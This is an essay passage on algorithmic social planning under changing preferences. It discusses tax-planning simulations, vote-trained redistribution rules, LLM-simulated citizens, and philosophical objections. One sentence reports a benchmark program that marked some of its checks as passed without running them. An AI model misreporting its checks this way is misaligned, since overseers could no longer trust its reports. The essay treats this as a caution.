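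However, a system that can change what people want can also change what they want to want. Influenced Bob, for example, may be proud of having seen through the official story. Asking for his preferences about his meta-preferences raises the same problem, because the system could have changed those too. Franklin and colleagues also warn against letting a weak meta-preference override a strong ordinary one. For example, a system should not make a man watch opera every night because he vaguely wishes he liked it. Meta-preferences are therefore most useful when a designer records them early, gives them limited weight and checks that people still hold them later.

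The canteen manager can use these standards to decide how to treat her diners, but not what to cook. She should tell them that people tend to grow fond of whatever she serves, let them bring their own lunch, and cook the other dish often enough that they can change their minds. Similarly, if the coat town and the boot town had both formed their tastes openly, with other goods in the shops and honest information about them, both sets of tastes would be legitimate, but a planner still couldn't use these standards to decide which town had the better arrangement.

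## Can an algorithm find the best social arrangement

Several research groups have built software that searches for good social rules. They first had to choose what the software would maximise and whether the people in the search could change as it ran.

### Tax rates learned in simulation

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, used reinforcement learning to search for the best income tax. In their simulation, four or ten agents move around a grid, collect wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coins. More skilled agents earn more per house. At the start of each of ten tax years, a planner sets a rate for every income bracket, and the agents share the revenue equally. Each agent learns to maximise its own utility, while the planner learns to maximise a social welfare function, which is an objective function for a whole society. Training is unstable because each side's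 best strategy depends on the other's, so the researchers let the agents practise under random taxes before the planner began to learn.

The researchers tried two social welfare functions. One averages the agents' utilities, giving more weight to those who earn less, and the other multiplies productivity by equality. For comparison, they used a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which sets tax rates according to how strongly incomes respond to tax. In a one-step economy that fits the formula's assumptions, the planner set almost the same rates as the formula. On the grid with four agents, it beat the formula by more than 8% on weighted utility and more than 12% on equality times productivity. With ten agents, the gains were about 2% and 8.6%. The test was reasonably hard because the researchers had tuned the formula to do as well as it could.

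The agents also learned to avoid tax by earning more in some years and less in others. In the four-agent world, the planner's rates were highest on middle incomes and lower on either side. Suppose, to use simpler invented rates, that the tax is 10% on the first 40 coins, 50% on the next 120 and 10% on the rest. An agent who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 128 in total, but one who earns 320 in the first year and nothing in the second pays only 80. Because the planner trained against agents who respond like this, Zheng and colleagues argue that their method escapes the Lucas critique. They are right about behaviour, but an agent's utility is always the same function of coins and effort, so the same work lowers its utility by as much in the tenth year as in the first, whatever it has done in between.

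The ranking of taxes also depends on the social welfare function. The Saez formula always beat a simplified version of the US federal tax on weighted utility, but often lost to it on equality times productivity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the results hold only if people cannot respond in ways the model leaves out. Real taxpayers could emigrate, campaign against the tax or come to care less about money. Zheng and colleagues warn that their results are not ready for use as policy.

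### Redistribution rules that people voted for

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) let people's votes define a good rule for dividing a shared fund. In each round of their game, one player receives 10 coins and the other three receive equal amounts of between 2 and 10. All four choose how many coins to put into the fund, which grows by 60% before a rule divides it among them.

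Suppose the rich player contributes 5 of her 10 coins and the other three players each contribute both of their coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. Dividing it equally gives everyone 4.4. Dividing it in proportion to contributions gives the rich player 8 and the others 3.2 each. Dividing it in proportion to the fraction of their own coins that players contributed gives her about 2.5 and the others about 5 each. She then gets back about half of what she put in, which helps to explain why rich players contributed little under this rule.

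The researchers recorded thousands of people playing and trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted. They then trained another program to design a rule that would win the most simulated votes. New groups of people played ten rounds under this rule and ten under a rival, then voted for the one they wanted to play again. The program's rule won 66% of the votes against equal division, 61% against division by contribution and 54.5% against division by fraction contributed. It also won 63% against human referees whom the researchers had trained and paid to win votes. The rule favours people who contribute a large fraction of what they have and returns almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half of it.

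The program's success depended on how well the simulated players resembled people. Another version, trained against simulated players who only maximised their own earnings, paid mainly the three poorer players when starting coins were unequal, so the rich player soon stopped contributing and the group as a whole earned less. Among real people, 57% preferred the rule based on human data.

Koster and colleagues argue that a democratic objective spares researchers from choosing one themselves. This is only partly true, because majority rule is also a choice, and they acknowledge that it can sacrifice a minority. Players' preferences about fairness could have changed during the game, but the researchers did not measure this. Each person voted once, after less than half an hour. About half the players played under each rule first, so the order does not favour either rule in the vote totals. The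 researchers could look for preference change by comparing the two halves. If, for example, 70% of those who started with a rule voted for it, but only 40% of those who played under it second did, early experience would be affecting the vote.

### Language models as citizens

In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) used a language model to simulate up to 100 workers. The workers' skill levels fit the distribution of American incomes, and each worker has a written persona, such as a 32-year-old entrepreneur who sees high taxes as a punishment for success. Another language model, the planner, proposes tax rates and observes how welfare responds. In some runs, workers lose utility if their personas find the tax unacceptable. In others, they vote each year on whether to replace the planner with a challenger, and the candidates write platforms to persuade them. Karten and colleagues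 report higher welfare than under the Saez formula, and further gains from voting.

Their social welfare function divides each worker's utility by her pre-tax income. If a tax leads someone to work half as many hours, her income halves and the weight on her utility doubles. A policy can therefore change the weights used to score it, even if nobody's preferences change. *TaxAgent* (2025) describes another language-model planner, which raised equality without much loss of productivity.

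*Artificial Institutions* (2026) changed only the rules of interaction in such simulations and kept the agents and payoffs the same. Outcomes changed by about as much as they do between very different families of language models. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let agents who shared a fishery propose laws as short computer programs, vote on them and live under the laws that passed. When fish were plentiful, this self-government raised the survival rate of whole communities by 22.5 percentage points, but the advantage disappeared when scarcity was deadly.

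Other systems use language models to help real people choose together. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) builds on a process in which Fish and colleagues asked hundreds of participants about chatbot personalisation and produced five statements meant to represent the range of their views in proportion. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) instead builds a single statement piece by piece, and one of its objectives is to make the least satisfied participant as satisfied as possible.

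*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes a system by Tessler and colleagues that lets opinions change. Software predicts how each participant would rank possible group statements, and participants then rank the best four. They write revisions of the winning statement, and the process repeats. Participants can learn from one another this way, but the first winning statement may also influence what they approve of in the next round.

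| System | Objective | Held fixed | Could preferences change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Weighted utility, or equality times productivity | Skills and utility formula | No |
| Koster and colleagues | Majority votes | Starting coins and the game itself | Perhaps, but not measured |
| Karten and colleagues | Income-weighted utility | Skills and, by assumption, preferences | No |
| Tessler and colleagues | Collective ranking of statements | The question under discussion | Yes, between rounds |

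### The argument from self-endorsed arrangements

All these systems find rules that score well on the objective they are given. A sceptic can accept this and still doubt that an algorithm could find the best arrangement for a real society. Some doubts concern computing power, as when Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Computational foundations of the human world*, ask whether anyone could compute a socially optimal outcome efficiently. The sceptical argument here would apply even if computing power were unlimited.

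It uses the idea of a self-endorsed arrangement, one that the people living under it, and shaped by it, rank above the alternatives.

1. The best social arrangement is the one that ranks highest by people's preferences.
2. Social arrangements change people's preferences.
3. Several different arrangements may therefore each be self-endorsed.
4. When they are, preferences alone cannot rank them against one another.

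An algorithm that has complete information about everybody's preferences may therefore be unable to find a best arrangement if it has no other standard. The coat town and the boot town are an example.

Premise 3 needs more than some change in preferences, because the change must be large enough and in the right direction. Suppose a share *p* of the population, more than half, prefers arrangement A to arrangement B. If everyone lives under B for a while, a fraction *c* of A's supporters switch to B and nobody switches the other way. B then has a majority if *p*(1 − *c*) is below one half, which means that

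c > 1 − 1/(2p)

If A starts with 55% support, B needs to convert about 9% of A's supporters to reach half the population. If A starts with 70%, B needs about 29% of them, and at 90% it needs about 44%. If people instead come to resent whatever arrangement they live under, there may be no arrangement that they endorse while living under it.

### Is the effect too small to matter?

One could reply that arrangements do change preferences, but not enough to support premise 3. This is persuasive when people largely agree. If a government cut off a city's clean water, half the residents would not come to prefer dirty water. The reply is weaker when people are closely divided. Its defenders could answer that in those cases the wrong choice disappoints only slightly more people than the right one. That is true if we only count people, but the 45% on one side may care far more than the other 55%.

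Small effects can also accumulate. If A starts with 70% support, and each year 2% of its remaining supporters switch to B and nobody switches back, B has a majority after 17 years. No feed experiment has lasted long enough to rule this out. The German studies suggest that an economic system can shape preferences over decades, although part of the gap between East and West may have other causes.

### Needs, capabilities and measured welfare

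One can also reject premise 1 and judge arrangements by something other than preferences, such as health, capabilities or survival. The measure in the fishery simulation, for example, was the number of surviving communities. If one arrangement leaves children malnourished and another feeds them, we can tell which is better without asking which one the adults have grown used to.

Finding the best social arrangement becomes difficult when good things conflict. Pałka thinks planning by algorithm might one day deliver more welfare than markets but leave people less free. A society would then have to choose between efficiency and freedom, and it couldn't work out how much of one to give up for the other by measuring either.

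In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley draws on the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius to describe a deeper problem with scoring whole populations. A simplified case with invented numbers illustrates the problem.

- In the first world, 10 people each have a very good life, worth 100 points.
- In the second, those 10 people have 101 points each, and 10,000 additional people have lives that are barely worth living, at 1 point each.
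- In the third, all 10,010 people have 2 points.

The second world seems better than the first, because the original people gain and the additional lives are worth living. The third seems better than the second, because everyone in it is equally well off and average wellbeing is higher. Yet many people would prefer the first to the third. An objective function gives each world one number, so it cannot reproduce all three judgements, even if the system learns the function from human feedback.

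Eckersley suggests letting the system treat some pairs of outcomes as impossible to compare. He proves that at least two comparisons in a circle of preferences must then be uncertain. If the system ranked the second outcome above the first and the third above the second with certainty, it would follow that the third ranks above the first, so that comparison could not be the only uncertain one.

These problems do not refute the reply. Somebody must choose a standard of welfare, but treating preferences as the standard is also a choice. An algorithm can't derive a list of basic needs from its search, but it can search for ways to meet those needs once people have settled on the list.

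### What informed people would want

Someone who appeals to idealised preferences accepts part of premise 1 but counts only what people would want with full information and careful thought. They deny premise 2 for those preferences. On this view, the coat town and the boot town disagree only because each knows too little about the other's way of life, so their residents would agree if they were fully informed and thought carefully.

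Idealised residents might agree, but nobody can ask them. Researchers could run a partial test by bringing together people from both towns, letting them try each other's clothes and hear the arguments, and then asking them separately to rank the two arrangements. If both groups moved towards the same ranking, premise 4 would lose much of its force for these two towns. If each group still preferred its own town's arrangement, a defender of idealised preferences could always say that they hadn't thought for long enough.

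### Comparing arrangements in simulation

Testing a rule in simulation spares real people from living under it, but the simulation must still treat preferences as either fixed or changeable. Holding them fixed, as the tax planners did, assumes that premise 2 is false. Letting them change requires predicting how they will change, and a small error can reverse the result. Suppose 70% of people prefer A, and living under B would convert 30% of them. Support for A would fall to 49%. A simulator that put the conversion rate at 25% would predict 52.5% support for A, wrongly implying that a majority would never endorse B.

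Simulated citizens probably can't predict such changes in preferences reliably. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026) cites a study by Bisbee and colleagues in which language models' answers matched the averages of human surveys but varied too little and shifted when the researchers reworded the prompts. Language models also learn from text by people who grew up under existing institutions, so they have little evidence about what people would want after thirty years under an institution that nobody has tried.

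The design of a simulation can also favour one side. In the benchmark by Fernández Salguero, the worlds reserved for the final test came largely from the same families as the training worlds, and the program marked some of its checks as passed without running them. He advises readers to be suspicious of a system that passes every test. An adversary program searched for conditions that would make the planner lose, but it took only 18 steps through ten kinds of disruption, so it could easily have missed some.

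Even a perfect simulator would not affect premise 4. It might correctly predict that people under A will prefer A and people under B will prefer B. This would be useful for the government to know in advance, but it would still have to choose between the two arrangements.

### Approval before and after

The last reply is that preferences can still rank two arrangements whenever people approve of the change both before and after it happens. The standard that a change must be an improvement by every set of preferences works this way for one person, and Carroll and colleagues think their framework could easily extend to a society whose combined preferences change.

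This test can identify real improvements. Suppose the canteen has been serving dish C, which almost nobody likes, and the diners would rather have either A or B. A change to either one passes, because the diners want it beforehand and are glad of it afterwards.

But the test then stops working where the sceptic says it will, because the diners reject any change from the dish they have grown used to. If the manager proposes B first, the canteen serves B from then on, even though most diners originally preferred A. Whoever decides the order of the proposals therefore decides the outcome, even though the diners approved each step.

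A planner still needs a policy for pairs that the test cannot rank. Eckersley lists options including doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random, looking for a clearly better alternative and doing more research, but he considers none of them ideal. For A and B, asking the diners would only repeat the problem, while a coin toss would at least stop the manager from imposing her own taste.

### Searching without a single optimum

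An algorithm can be useful even if it cannot identify one best arrangement. Carroll and colleagues point out that people generally manage to help one another in acceptable ways without an agreed theory of how to help someone whose preferences are changing. The precautions below also aim only for acceptable results. None of the systems described here set rules that a real society lived under, so the case for these precautions rests on the argument above.

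A planner can start by excluding any plan that is worse than some alternative by every standard: people's original preferences, the preferences that each plan would produce, and measures such as health. Software could sort through millions of plans in this way, but many will remain. A self-endorsed plan always survives because its own residents rank it first. This is true even of a plan that has led people to expect very little, unless the planner also requires a minimum standard of health or freedom that their approval cannot override.

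Small, reversible trials limit the damage from mistakes, but they may be too short to reveal slow changes in preferences. Even simulated workers need time to adjust. When Karten and colleagues changed the tax every 8 steps, welfare reached only 62% of the best achievable level, compared with 90% when they changed it every 128 steps. People's tastes may take years to settle. A trial long enough to show such changes is also long enough to cause them, so the planner may be able to restore the old rules but not the old preferences. She should therefore decide before the trial whose preferences will count at the end.

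Running different arrangements side by side gives researchers a comparison group. Suppose 60% of people in two similar towns favour public housing. One town builds a lot of it and the other builds none. Five years later, support is 75% in the first town and 55% in the second. If the towns would otherwise have followed the same trend, the difference in policy explains the 20-point gap. Researchers still cannot tell how much of the gap each policy caused, because national opinion may have shifted support in both towns. People may also move to the town they prefer, as many East Germans did, which would widen the gap without changing anyone's mind.

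Helbing (2013) argues in *Google as God?* that social diversity also helps a society adapt and recover from shocks, and he opposes optimising society from the top partly for this reason. If every town had followed the same plan, nobody would know how to run the alternative when the plan failed. However, some people have to live under the worse arrangement while the comparison lasts, and some systems, such as a currency or a railway gauge, work badly if every town chooses its own.

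Records of earlier preferences let people see how much their preferences have changed. Without them, residents who have grown used to an arrangement may sincerely believe they always wanted it. But detailed records threaten privacy, and Helbing points to the secret ballot as evidence that people need to form opinions unobserved. Anonymous totals protect privacy better, but they miss individual changes that cancel out. Earlier arrangements also shaped earlier preferences, so the records should inform a decision but not be enough to block it.

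It also helps to have one body set the objective and another optimise it. An office that does both can choose the goals it finds easiest to reach, or count success in changing people as success in serving them. Koster and colleagues want elected representatives to keep control of implementing policies. This separation works better if outsiders can understand the result. The rule that won the votes in Koster and colleagues' game was simple enough to draw as a chart, whereas Zheng and colleagues could give no intuitive explanation of their tax schedules. Zheng and colleagues also worry that somebody could use a future version to increase inequality and justify it by citing the authority of an AI system, and they recommend open code.

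This division of power slows decisions down, and it is never complete. If voters set the objective and the planning office shapes their preferences, the office indirectly influences its own instructions. An independent body could survey people's preferences and publish any changes that seem to result from the plan, but it would need money and access to data that the planning office might not want to share.

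### The cost of waiting

All these precautions take time, and delay can do serious harm. Suppose a new system of clinics would save 200 lives a year across a country. A five-year trial in a tenth of the country would save about 100 people, but about 900 others would die whom an immediate national reform would have saved. If the clinics turned out to be dangerous, the same trial would prevent most of the deaths that a national reform would cause. The right amount of caution depends on the likely harm from each mistake and on whether anyone could undo it.

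Waiting also preserves the present arrangement, which has shaped the people who now defend it. A rule that requires unusually strong evidence for any change favours those people's preferences, which may not deserve it. Carroll and colleagues describe a trade-off between using conservative methods, which may favour inaction, and making difficult judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

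Preferences also change when a government declines to plan. Pałka suggests that people might give up freedom for convenience in many small, voluntary steps, until they live in an algorithmically planned economy that nobody decided to create. Companies would change people's preferences throughout, so voters might already like the result by the time anyone proposed a vote on it.
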